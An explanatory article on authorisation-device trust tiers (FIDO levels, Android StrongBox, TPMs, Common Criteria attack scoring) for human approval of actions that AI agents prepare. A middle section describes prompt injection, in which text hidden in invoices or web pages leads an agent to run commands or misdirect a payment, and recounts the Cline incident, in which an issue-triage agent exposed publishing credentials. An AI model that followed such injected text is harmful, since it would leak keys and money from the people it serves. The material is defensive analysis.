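# Hardware trust tiers for authorisation devices and what each tier protects against

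## What is an authorisation device, and whom must it withstand?

An authorisation device is hardware or software that holds a cryptographic key and uses it to sign a person's approval of one action. USB security keys, phones with fingerprint readers and cryptocurrency hardware wallets can all do this. These devices matter more now that AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software) publish code, change live systems and start payments. A company that lets an agent prepare payments may still want a named employee to approve the large ones, and it wants proof of that approval that the agent could not have produced alone.

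Engineers sort these devices into tiers by where the key is stored. The lowest tier keeps it in an ordinary file, a higher tier in an isolated part of a phone's or laptop's processor, and a still higher tier in a separate chip that resists tampering. Higher tiers are often safer, but each tier protects against only some attacks. For example, a chip that withstands laboratory attacks does not stop its owner from approving a payment because of a false invoice.

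### Keys, signatures and challenges

A digital signature relies on two related numbers. The signer uses the private key, which stays secret, to produce signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. If s = Sign(private key, message), then Verify(public key, message, s) succeeds only for that exact message, so changing one digit of an amount makes the check fail. In practice, the software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, using a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A small device can then sign a long document by signing its hash, so the device may never handle the document itself.

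A valid signature proves that the key signed the message, but not when. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, notes that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not protect against replay: someone who recorded the approval of a payment could send the same approval to the bank again next week. To prevent this, the relying party (the service that checks the signature and then carries out or refuses the action) generates a new random number, called a challenge, for each request and accepts it only once. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind the passkeys that many websites accept in place of passwords, requires the relying party to generate the challenge in an environment it trusts and to reject any reply that does not match. The standard recommends a challenge of at least 16 bytes, which allows 2^128 possible values, far too many to guess.

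Under the same standard, the device is expected never to reveal the private key to anyone, "not even to the owner of the authenticator". The owner can use the key but cannot copy it. If the device works as intended, someone who takes over the owner's computer cannot copy it either.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose a small manufacturer lets an agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent runs on the finance manager's laptop, which is the host. The finance manager is the approver, and the bank is the relying party. The bank will not release a large payment without a signature that represents the approver's consent. The manager has already enrolled an authorisation device with the bank. The device generated a key pair for use only with this bank, kept the private key, and sent the public key to the bank, which stored it with the company's account.

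Now an invoice for $50,000 arrives.

1. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment of $50,000 to the supplier.
2. The bank holds the payment. It draws up a record containing the payee, the amount and a fresh challenge, and sends this to the host.
3. The host forwards the record, or only its hash, to the device.
4. The approver reads the request on a screen and consents with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
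5. The device signs, and includes in the signed data a note of whether it detected only a touch or also checked who was there.
6. The host carries the signature back. The bank checks that it knows the key and has not revoked it, that the challenge is its own and unused, that the signed record matches the payment it is holding, and that the signature is valid. Then it pays.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, sets out much the same sequence as part of a credential system for agents that has not yet been built. The design adds a counter that must rise with every signature, because a failure to rise suggests that somebody has cloned the key. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, and the security-key maker Yubico describe a commercial version. In it, IBM's software flags a $500,000 transfer as needing a human decision, a service from the identity company Auth0 sends the decision maker a request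 naming the sum and the payee, and the decision maker taps a hardware key. The tap creates what Kaul calls "cryptographic proof of presence".

Proving that someone was present does not prove that they approved a payment. An ordinary passkey login essentially signs the challenge and the website's address, not the payee or amount. For the signature to show consent to a specific payment, the signed data must include that payment. In Ganesan's design, the approver's passkey signs the hash of a record that names the action. Otherwise, the bank could prove only that the finance manager touched a device at about the time $50,000 left the account.

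Every message to and from the device passes through the host. The host cannot forge a signature, but it controls what reaches the device and very often what the approver sees.

### Three jobs in one device

The device has to protect the key, establish that a person consented, and show that person what they are approving. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standards for passkeys and related systems, lists key protection, user consent and transaction confirmation as separate measures in its security analysis of those systems (2022). It does not place them all in the device. Client software, usually the browser or operating system on the host, presents the consent prompt, and a secure display on the device is optional.

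The tiers mostly reflect how well a device protects its key, which is also what people usually mean when they call a device secure.

Consent is harder to establish because no device can measure it directly, so the standards use two substitutes. User presence means only that someone touched the device. User verification means that the device also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face to tell the enrolled person from a stranger. W3C points out that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, in which case the bank cannot tell them apart. Neither test can establish user consent as W3C defines it, because that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts".

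Requiring a touch is still worthwhile. NIST treats a required human action as a countermeasure to malware that would otherwise use a connected device without the owner's knowledge. Malware can request many signatures, but it cannot press the button. It can, however, wait until the owner expects to press the button and submit its own request then.

The third job depends on a trusted display, which is a screen that the host cannot alter. Many devices have no screen at all, and for those W3C leaves the prompts to the host. For example, a finance manager might approve payments with a USB key that has an excellent chip and one button. Malware on the laptop changes the payee before the proposal reaches the bank, then shows the manager the genuine supplier's name. When the manager presses the button, the device signs a payment to the thief's account without leaking its key, and every check at the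 bank succeeds.

Other devices fail in the opposite way. A banking app on a phone may show the payee and the amount in full but store its key in a file that malware can copy. A smart card left unlocked in its reader all day may protect its key very well but sign whatever the laptop sends. The question "How secure is the device?" therefore has at least three answers, and a buyer who is given only one has probably been told how well the device protects its key.

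### Why the agent's host is a poor place for the key

People have kept private keys on their own computers for decades, with mixed results. Ganesan gives three reasons why agents make this practice worse: they read untrusted text as part of their work, they start other programs whose behaviour their own safeguards do not monitor, and they act at machine speed, with no human checking each step.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who hides an instruction in an invoice or a web page may get the agent to follow it, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent can also run commands, it can read any file that the approver's ordinary programs can read, and send it elsewhere. The safety of a key stored in such a file therefore depends on the agent's judgement about everything it reads.

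Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, lost control of a credential for publishing its software. In December 2025 the company set an AI agent to sort incoming reports on its public code repository. Anybody could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline itself called this set-up "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The agent's permissions were narrow, but the arrangement opened a path to the company's publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, and Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. While replacing its credentials, the company then deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February an outsider used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current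 version for about eight hours. It did little damage because it only installed another, legitimate program.

The stolen item was a token, a secret string that works for whoever holds it, from any machine, until someone revokes it. That is why it still worked eight days after the disclosure. A private key in a readable file would have had the same weakness. If the publishing credential had been a key inside a separate device, the attacker could have requested signatures only while they had access to Cline's systems. If the device had also required a touch, an employee would have had to provide it. The drawback is that nobody is there to touch the device when software is built automatically at night. Cline instead stopped publishing with long-lived tokens and now uses credentials tied to one specific automated process.

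Moving the key off the host therefore prevents an intruder from stealing it and using it at leisure, but the intruder can still request a signature. Whether the intruder gets one depends on the other two jobs.

### The attackers

Eight kinds of attacker account for most of what can go wrong with the $50,000 payment.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | The attempt on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote phisher | A false website or a telephone, and no access to the company's machines | Persuades the approver to approve something for the attacker |
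| Text that misleads the agent | Words in an invoice, email or web page that the agent reads | Leads the agent to propose a payment to the wrong account |
| Malicious code on the host | The same rights as the approver's own programs | Copies a key from the disk, or sends its own requests to the device |
| Compromised operating system | Control of the host's screen, keyboard and memory | Shows the supplier's name while the device signs for another account |
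| Thief with simple tools | The device itself and cheap equipment | Guesses the PIN, or finds that the device asks for none |
| Laboratory that opens the chip | The device, specialists, costly instruments and time | Extracts the private key |
| Someone who alters the device before delivery | The device before its owner receives it | Plants a weakness, or substitutes a device whose key the attacker knows |
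| Approver who gives the device away | The device and its PIN, with the owner's agreement | Approves the payment as if they were the owner |

An attack from one row can enable an attack from another. Text that misleads an agent into running a command can put malicious code on the host, which is roughly the route that Cline's set-up left open. Malware that records a PIN makes it much easier for a thief who later takes the device to use it. The FIDO Alliance makes the related point that an attacker needs only one class of attack to succeed, so a device that resists laboratory attacks very well but is weak against malware is weak for most purposes.

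The rows also differ in how many victims one attacker can reach. The FIDO Alliance calls an attack scalable when adding another target costs almost nothing. Phishing, misleading text and malware are all scalable, and an attacker can use them against thousands of companies from one place. Stealing a device or opening a chip yields one victim at a time, though one may be enough if the key can authorise a large enough payment. Altering devices before delivery could be scalable or not, depending on whether the attacker intercepts a single parcel or gets into the factory. The FIDO Alliance adds that people understand the need to protect an object from theft much better than they understand software attacks. So the approver will probably notice a missing device long before noticing a compromised laptop.

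Passkeys handle phishing better than any other threat. The key works only for the bank's real address, so a false site can't get a signature that the bank would accept. But the phisher can also telephone the manager and talk them into approving a payment at the real bank. The threat list in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* also includes the cruder method of sending approval requests repeatedly until the person approves one to make them stop.

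No single standard or design is meant to stop every attacker in the table. Ganesan's threat model covers injected text and malicious code with ordinary rights. It excludes attackers with administrator control of the developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, and approvers who knowingly approve something harmful. NIST lists the interception of a device on its way to the user. The FIDO Alliance's analysis excludes physical attacks that weaken a device its owner then keeps using. Each of these limits is reasonable for its purpose, but two devices described as "secure" can protect against almost entirely different attackers.

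The approver may also hand the device to someone else. NIST concedes that where users collude with attackers, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". The finance manager who lends a colleague the device and PIN before a holiday may mean no harm, but if the colleague uses them, the bank receives a valid signature from an enrolled key, with user verification, and pays the $50,000.

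## Which tiers do the standards define?

The FIDO Alliance certifies authorisation devices, which it calls authenticators, at five levels. The FIDO Alliance's *Security Certification* lists them in ascending order as L1, L1+, L2, L3 and L3+. It describes the attacker that a device at each level should withstand, so buyers can choose a level based on the threat they face. Every certified device must reach L1, and manufacturers may apply for a higher level.

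### The five FIDO levels

L1 is open to any device, hardware or software. The manufacturer fills in a questionnaire, and the FIDO Alliance's secretariat reviews the answers without involving a laboratory. The chart lists phishing and replay as the attacks that L1 devices withstand. *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025), the much longer FIDO Alliance document behind the chart, adds attacks by ordinary applications without special rights, as long as the operating system is genuine. But the FIDO Alliance also grants L1 to programs that have no effective protection against most other applications on the same machine. The bank can therefore take an L1 certificate as evidence that the device follows the protocol correctly, but can infer very little from it about who else could copy the finance manager's key.

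L1+ is for software that cannot rely on the hardware for protection and must guard its key on an operating system that an attacker may already control. Manufacturers usually try to do this with white-box cryptography, which mixes the key into the program's calculations so that it never appears whole in memory, and with checks that detect tampering. The FIDO Alliance expects the result to withstand other applications and malware that temporarily gains administrator rights. A laboratory then tries to extract the key or change how the program behaves, with a limit of 40 person-days within ten weeks, though criminals can take longer.

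At L2, the device must run in what the FIDO Alliance calls a restricted operating environment, which hardware separates from the normal operating system. The attacker at this level permanently controls the normal operating system, including the kernel, its most privileged part. USB security keys and trusted execution environments (TEEs) on phones qualify. The restricted environment may share a processor, memory and cache with the normal operating system. An accredited laboratory reviews the design documents but does not attack the device.

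L2 therefore ranks above L1+ even though its test is lighter. The levels are ordered by the strength of the attacker that the design should withstand, not by the amount of evidence behind each one. A cautious buyer might reasonably prefer an L2 device to an L1+ app for protection against malware, because hardware isolation is a stronger kind of defence, but L2 certification doesn't require anyone to try to break the device.

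L3 adds protection against an attacker who has the device in hand. This attacker can probe the circuit board, measure the chip's emissions and cause a limited range of faults, but does not open the chip. An accredited laboratory tests the device by attacking it. The certification also builds on a certificate from either Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, or GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and TEEs. Examples in the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3* include a USB key with a certified operating system and a good tamper-resistant case, and a certified TEE whose memory chip sits directly on top of the processor, which makes the connections between them hard to reach. A TEE can therefore qualify for L3 as well as L2, depending on its construction and certificates.

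L3+ requires a secure element of the grade used in smart cards. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+*, the device should hold off for weeks to months an attacker with a professional electronics laboratory who opens the chip's package and works directly on the silicon. A laboratory again tests the device by attacking it. Few devices have reached this level under recent versions of CTAP, the protocol that connects a host to an authenticator. In December 2025, Microwaves & RF's *SECORA ID V2 Platform Enables FIDO Level 3+ Secured Authentication* reported the first L3+ certificates for CTAP 2.1, which went to products built on a chip platform from Infineon.

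None of these levels requires a screen. The FIDO Alliance's requirements (2020) make a display for confirming transactions optional even at L3+.

### L2+ and the meaning of a certificate

The 2020 edition also listed an L2+ level, which the current chart omits. At that time, the FIDO Alliance meant L1+, L2 and L2+ to protect against the same attacker, someone who has compromised the operating system. L1+ used white-box cryptography, L2 used an isolated environment, and L2+ used a certified isolated environment.

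The 2025 requirements still define L2+, now with a stronger attacker who can also exploit the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. The isolated environment must therefore have resources entirely its own. The FIDO Alliance lists the example devices for this level as "TBD" and notes that no outside certification scheme is available yet, so buyers cannot currently look for L2+ on a product.

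A certificate shows the level a manufacturer chose to certify to, and the hardware may withstand much stronger attacks than that level covers. In 2020, for example, the FIDO Alliance gave L3+ as the typical level for a smart card or secure element. Under the 2025 requirements, the same hardware gets L2 by default, and L3 or L3+ only if it already has an outside certificate. The *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, a tool from the security-key seller Token2 for browsing the FIDO Alliance's device records, lists a smart card from Chunghwa Telecom at L1 and Yubico's YubiKey 5 Series at L2. The smart card may contain the more resistant chip despite its lower level. A company that fears laboratory attacks should still treat an L1 or L2 device as unproven against them, since the certificate gives no evidence either way.

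### What the key may sign

Under the 2020 rules, a device at L1 or L2 must protect its key but need not restrict it to signing valid FIDO messages. The FIDO Alliance says that something outside the device could therefore assemble the data that the key signs, which matters when the device is used for approvals.

To see why this matters, consider what a passkey signature covers. Under W3C's standard, the device signs two pieces of data joined end to end:

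s = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ hash of client data)

The browser assembles the client data, which include the challenge and the website's address. The authenticator data include a hash of the relying party's identity, a counter and the flags that record user presence and user verification.

A device that restricts its key writes the flags itself, based on what it has detected. If the manager's device instead signs any data it receives, malware on the laptop can write the authenticator data, set the user verification flag and send it all to be signed. The malware needs nothing from the manager unless the device requires a touch before each signature, and even then the bank receives a touch recorded as a fingerprint check. A program could also send a device with an unrestricted key data that looks like an unrelated document but is in fact an approval for the bank.

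Restricting the key guarantees only the form of the message, since the hash of the client data still comes from the host.

The FIDO Alliance is revising this rule, and its documents are not yet consistent. Version 1.5.1 of the requirements, dated October 2025, applies the rule only from L2+ upwards, which exempts L1, L1+ and L2. Version 1.6, which has an earlier date of March 2025, labels the rule "L2 and higher" but includes no L2 test for it. A draft of version 1.7, *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), adds a check of the design documents at L2, although an introductory note still exempts that level. Until the FIDO Alliance settles the rule, a bank that relies on the flags should either require L3 or ask the manufacturer which component writes them.

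### Android's three levels

Android gives each key one of three security levels based on where it is held: software, trusted environment or StrongBox. Keys on the same phone can have different levels, even within one app.

A software key depends on the normal operating system for its protection. Recent phones rarely need this level. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code and the rules for phone makers, requires an isolated environment for keys on any device with a secure lock screen. Phones that launched with an earlier version of Android are exempt unless they have a fingerprint reader.

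At the trusted-environment level, operations on keys run in a TEE or in a comparable environment that a hypervisor isolates. The isolation must block every route by which the kernel or an ordinary program could read the environment's internal state, including direct memory access, in which a component reads memory without going through the processor. The isolated environment must also check the lock-screen PIN or password, and keys that depend on this check become usable only after it succeeds.

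StrongBox requires a separate secure element. An older edition of the rules, the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, lists what the hardware must have:

- its own processor, which shares no cache, working memory or coprocessor with the main one
- protection against any shared peripheral that could alter its work or extract information from it
- an internal clock, accurate to about 10%, that the main processor cannot manipulate
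- a true random number generator, because an attacker could guess keys made from predictable numbers
- resistance to physical penetration, to induced faults and to side-channel attacks

The clock matters because some keys have time limits, such as a short period of use after a fingerprint check. Malware that could slow the clock might extend that period. The main processor may still block access to StrongBox, so malware can stop the finance manager from approving anything, but blocking access should not give it the key.

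Phone makers also have to show that the chip meets this standard. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) requires either certification under a recognised profile for secure chips or an evaluation by an accredited laboratory against "high" attack potential, the top attacker grade in Common Criteria.

A secure element has little memory, so StrongBox keeps each private key in an encrypted file in the phone's ordinary storage. It encrypts the private key under a key derived from a master secret that stays in the chip. When an app needs a signature, the chip decrypts the private key into its own isolated memory, uses it and erases the decrypted copy. Malware can copy the encrypted file, but the file is useless without that particular chip. A factory reset replaces the master secret, which makes all the old files unreadable.

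StrongBox protects the check on the person less well. A TEE on the main processor typically compares the fingerprint, then sends the secure element a short-lived token confirming the match. The operating system cannot forge this token because only the TEE and the secure element share the secret that authenticates it. A PIN is more exposed because the owner types it through the normal operating system. As Google acknowledges, an attacker who controls that system can record the PIN and replay it. The attacker could then use a StrongBox key to approve a payment without attacking the chip.

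Google argues that this division is sensible because screens, sensors and fingerprint matching are too complex to evaluate at the highest grade, and certifying only the key store keeps the certified part small. Google has a stake in this argument, which concerns what European regulators should require of digital identity wallets. The argument is fairly convincing for the protection of keys, but a certificate for the key store would not cover user consent.

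### Apple's Secure Enclave, the TPM and the HSM

Apple's Secure Enclave falls between Android's two hardware levels. It has its own processor and start-up code and encrypts the memory it uses, so malware that controls the phone or Mac should not be able to read its keys. But it sits on the same silicon as the main processor and uses part of the same working memory, which the StrongBox rules do not allow. Its design comes closest to the FIDO Alliance's description of L2+. One of the Alliance's hardware examples, a processor with strong memory encryption and integrity protection, gets L2 by default and a higher level only with an outside certificate. These comparisons are of design and do not rate any Apple product.

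A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can belong to different tiers because the name refers to a standard set of functions that manufacturers can build in more than one way. The FIDO Alliance lists a certified TPM, along with a certified secure element, as an example of L3+ hardware. That fits a TPM made as a separate, tamper-resistant chip. A firmware TPM runs in an isolated part of the main processor and is closer to L2. A laptop's specification sheet may say only "TPM 2.0", without indicating which kind it is. Neither kind normally has its own button or screen, so both depend on the laptop for consent and display.

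Hardware security modules (HSMs) in data centres fall outside the FIDO levels because the FIDO Alliance does not allow cloud services to be part of an authenticator. Buyers usually compare them by their rating under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Google points out that remote HSMs rely on the user's own, less thoroughly certified software to capture a PIN, a fingerprint or the user's intent.

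### Comparing the tiers

The schemes line up only roughly, mainly because they rate different things. Android's levels describe where a key is held, while the FIDO Alliance rates the whole authenticator, including the software that prepares the message. An app that keeps its key in a TEE but runs the rest of its code in the normal operating system qualifies only for FIDO L1, and the FIDO Alliance lists a mobile phone with a hardware key store at that level. StrongBox is therefore not equivalent to L3+, even though the chips may be equally hard to attack.

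However, an Android app can create a key that requires a fingerprint for every signature, and the secure hardware enforces this requirement. The L1 rating does not reflect this protection. If the bank can confirm that the key has this setting, a signature made with it shows that a fingerprint check took place, regardless of how the flags are set.

The table compares the tiers by how well they protect the key from copying or extraction. It doesn't cover malware that only requests signatures. It also leaves out phishing, because phishing resistance comes from the passkey protocol, not the tier. The levels in brackets are the nearest equivalents, and a given product may not be certified to them.

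| Tier | Typical device | Attacker withstood | Attacker not withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software key (L1; Android software) | Key file on a laptop; simple phone app | Ordinary programs, if the operating system keeps them away from the key | Malware with the approver's own rights on many laptops; a compromised operating system |
| Hardened software key (L1+) | Banking app with white-box cryptography | Other apps; malware with temporary administrator rights | Malware with lasting control of the operating system |
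| Isolated environment (L2; Android trusted environment) | Phone with a TEE; laptop with a firmware TPM | Malware with lasting control of the operating system | Someone who attacks the hardware; possibly malware that controls the hypervisor |
| Separate device without proof of physical resistance (L2) | USB security key | Malware on the host | Possibly a skilled thief; a laboratory |
| Separate processor on the main chip (closest to L2+) | iPhone or Mac with a Secure Enclave | A compromised operating system | Possibly a laboratory, unless a certificate covers physical attacks |
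| Hardware with tested physical resistance (L3) | Certified TEE; USB key with a certified operating system and a tamper-resistant case | A thief who probes the board, measures emissions or causes limited faults | A laboratory that opens the chip |
| Certified secure element (L3+; the chip behind Android StrongBox) | High-grade smart card; some phones; certified TPM chip | A professional laboratory working for weeks to months | A laboratory with more time or a newly discovered method |

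## How is resistance to attack measured?

Evaluation laboratories score each attack on the time, skill, inside information, sample devices and equipment it needs. Harder attacks get more points, and the total is called the attack potential. Laboratories use scores because descriptions such as "a thief with simple tools" or "a professional laboratory" are too vague to test a chip against. The lowest-scoring attack that works decides the product's rating, because a real attacker would choose the easiest way in.

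The European Union uses this method in the EUCC, its certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The scoring rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of the rules applicable in December 2025. Version 2 clarified how to treat closely guarded design information and left the rating bands unchanged.

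These rules cover smart cards, secure elements and TPMs. HSMs have a separate but related method, and the Commission's list of recommended security profiles puts TEEs in neither group. Smart cards got a separate table early on because, according to slides from CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, attack research was moving extremely quickly and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

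### Finding an attack, then repeating it

ENISA divides every attack into two phases. In identification, an attacker invents the attack, shows that it works on the product, and produces a script, which is a full set of instructions. In exploitation, a second attacker follows the script on another device of the same kind. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases, but a bank that relies on these devices needs to know how much effort each one takes, because an attack that took a year to invent may take an afternoon to repeat once somebody has published it. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything, and admits that rival criminals might not.

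Each phase earns points for five factors.

Elapsed time is how long the phase takes. Evaluators can estimate it from partial results, so they can score a four-month attack without spending four months on it.

Expertise has four grades. A layman has no special skill. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and run off-the-shelf tools from the manual. An expert can devise or adapt attacks, or operate instruments that take more than a manual to learn. The top grade, multiple experts, is for attacks that need experts in clearly different fields.

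Knowledge of the product measures how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The lowest level is public documents, followed by material under a non-disclosure agreement ("restricted"), material known only to particular teams ("sensitive"), and secrets that only a handful of employees can see. The script normally contains whatever the second attacker needs to know, so this factor rarely adds points in exploitation.

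Access to samples is the number of devices the attacker needs, which may be more than one if the attack destroys some of them. The equipment rating depends mainly on the purchase price of each instrument: "standard" up to €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000, and "bespoke" above that.

A sixth factor, the use of special samples, applies only to identification. Manufacturers sometimes give laboratories chips that can run test software without the usual countermeasures ("open samples"), or chips whose secrets the laboratory already knows. These save time, but a criminal would have to steal them, so ENISA has the laboratory score the attack twice, with and without them, and normally keep the lower total.

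| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
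| Access to samples | Under 10 devices 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke instruments 7/8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The attack potential A is the sum of both columns:

A = (T₁ + X₁ + K₁ + S₁ + E₁ + O₁) + (T₂ + X₂ + K₂ + S₂ + E₂)

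Here T is time, X expertise, K knowledge, S samples, E equipment and O open samples. Subscript 1 marks identification and subscript 2 marks exploitation. Evaluators may add a few points under S if the chip's packaging is hard to remove and the manufacturer has included it in the evaluation.

Two rules can override the arithmetic. First, if any factor is "not practical", meaning that the attack would be useless to an attacker, the product gets the top rating against that attack. For example, if a manufacturer makes 20,000 devices, ENISA sets the threshold for "not practical" at 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. Second, if all devices of a model share a secret, exploitation earns no points, because nobody needs to repeat the work once the first attacker has extracted it.

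### From points to AVA_VAN

Common Criteria grades the search for weaknesses on a scale from 1 to 5, called AVA_VAN. To pass at a given level, a product must have no known practical attack that scores below the matching band.

| Lowest-scoring attack | The product resists attackers with | AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 points | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 1 and 2 |
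| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

The previous version of the rules had the same bands, as reproduced in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026). The bands apply only to this points table. The general Common Criteria method uses different points and thresholds, so a score such as "23 points" means little without the scale.

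Manufacturers more often advertise an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. The official Common Criteria names for these levels describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. EAL1 is "functionally tested", EAL4 is "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. An EAL is a package of requirements on documents, design, development and testing, and AVA_VAN is one item in it.

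The plus sign in "EAL5+" means that the manufacturer met at least one requirement beyond the standard EAL5 package, but the label doesn't show which one. EAL5 normally includes AVA_VAN.4, which covers resistance to attackers with moderate potential. If the extra requirement is AVA_VAN.5, the product has to resist attackers with high potential. If it is better security at the development site, the product may have been tested only against attackers with moderate potential.

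A chip with a lower EAL may even have been tested against a stronger attacker. EAL4 normally includes only AVA_VAN.3, but the EU's rules for digital identity wallets, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, combine an EAL4 evaluation with vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. A chip that meets these rules has been tested against a stronger attacker than many EAL5+ chips have. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) describes secure elements as offering at least AVA_VAN.4, so the term "secure element" doesn't show whether a chip reached AVA_VAN.5. The buyer needs the AVA_VAN number, which the Commission requires certification reports to include in their summary.

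### Scoring the FIDO Alliance's example devices

In 2020 the FIDO Alliance published scores for several hypothetical devices, using an earlier edition of the smart-card method. The scores show how much the memory's position matters when an attacker tries to tap or alter signals inside a device.

A laptop whose memory sits in a socket scores 18, which is in the basic band. Burying the wires to the memory inside the circuit board does not change the score. A phone with its memory stacked on top of the processor scores 20, still basic but one point short of the next band. Putting the memory and processor in one package raises the score to 23, or enhanced-basic. A simple chip with both on the same piece of silicon reaches 27, or moderate, and a secure element with hardware countermeasures reaches 33, or high. The FIDO Alliance gave L3+ as the typical level for both the simple chip and the secure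 element, although they fall in different bands.

These scores cover only physical probing and manipulation. The FIDO Alliance warns that side-channel attacks or fault injection might be easier, and an open debugging connection could be even easier to exploit. The phone's 20 points therefore measure the difficulty of only one way to attack it. If a laboratory found a side-channel attack that scored 14 points, the phone would have no rating.

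### Scoring an invented attack

Suppose a criminal group wants the private key inside the finance manager's authorisation device. The group buys 15 devices of the same model and spends two months learning to extract their keys, using an instrument that costs €250,000 and a technical manual that the manufacturer releases only under a non-disclosure agreement. It then steals the manager's device and needs three days, the same instrument and an expert operator to repeat the attack.

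| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted manual | 2 | Only the script | 0 |
| Access to samples | 15 devices | 1 | One device | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Open samples | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable | – |
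| Total | | 18 | | 14 |

The sum is 32, only one point above the threshold, so if the group has no easier attack, the device resists attackers with high potential and can pass at AVA_VAN.5. The attack still works, however. A high rating means that the known attacks are expensive, and a group that expects to steal several million dollars may well pay for one.

Now suppose the price of the instrument falls to €180,000. Its category changes from bespoke to specialised, which removes two points from each phase. The total drops to 28 and the rating to moderate, although the chip is unchanged. If the manual then leaks and a new version of the instrument is simple enough for a proficient operator to repeat the attack, the total falls to 24 and the rating to enhanced-basic.

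The shared-secret rule has a larger effect. If the two months of work had revealed a secret common to every device of that model, and that secret were enough to approve payments, the attack would score no exploitation points and its total would be 18, which is basic. This is one reason to prefer devices that generate their own keys.

In workshop slides, Thiebeauld (2015) scores a more realistic case, the extraction of an encryption key from a secure element by statistical analysis. Identification takes under a month and needs an expert, specialised equipment and critical design information, for 17 points. Exploitation takes under a day and needs a proficient attacker with specialised equipment, for 9 points. The total of 26 is rated moderate, but 6 of those points come from the design information being secret. If that information became public, the same attack would score 20, which is rated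 basic.

The bank can also make an attack impractical by revoking the key quickly. In the invented attack, the thieves need three days with the stolen device. If the manager reports the loss that evening and the bank revokes the key, the key they extract is useless. ENISA gives a similar example of a card whose keys the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is not practical. A key that works across a whole system could still be worth a year's effort. Revocation helps only if the manager notices the loss, so the points understate the danger from a thief who can return the device unnoticed.

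### What the laboratory did not find

An evaluation can score only the attacks that the laboratory knows or discovers in a limited time, and an attacker can keep looking after the evaluation ends. ENISA's guidance for AVA_VAN.5 is to spend about three person-months testing a new chip, and one to three testing a product built on an already certified chip. The laboratory must consider a catalogue of known attack types, from side-channel analysis to physical changes to the circuit, and should look for others.

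The AVA_VAN level also affects how widely evaluators read. Under *CEM:2022* (2022), Common Criteria's general evaluation manual, evaluators at levels 1 and 2 need to know the flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From level 3 upwards, they are also expected to search conference papers and university theses, where new hardware attacks usually appear first. At every level, evaluators check that the chip implements its cryptographic algorithms correctly, but the manual excludes weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

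Buyers can conclude little from a report that lists no serious attacks. FMV, the Swedish agency that certifies products under Common Criteria, explains that evaluators typically do not recognise attacks far above the tested level as potential vulnerabilities, and need to report only the remaining ones in the next band up. The absence of laboratory attacks from an AVA_VAN.2 report is therefore no evidence that the product resists them. Even the top level is no guarantee, since certified secure elements carried one flaw for years before researchers found it.

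### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies to a defined target of evaluation, which may be only part of the product. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a webinar from two European standards bodies, defines a secure element as a chip, an environment for running programs on it, and at least one application. The chip's certificate need not cover the application. A draft European standard, listed in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers the platform at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, while another standard covers the applications on it.

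In the finance manager's device, the application is the program that receives the payment record, checks for a touch and has the chip sign. An error in this program could let malware obtain signatures even while the key stays safe in an AVA_VAN.5 chip. The EUCC addresses this through composite evaluation, in which a laboratory reuses the certified chip's evaluation results and tests the application running on the chip. A manufacturer that advertises only the chip's certificate may not have had the application tested.

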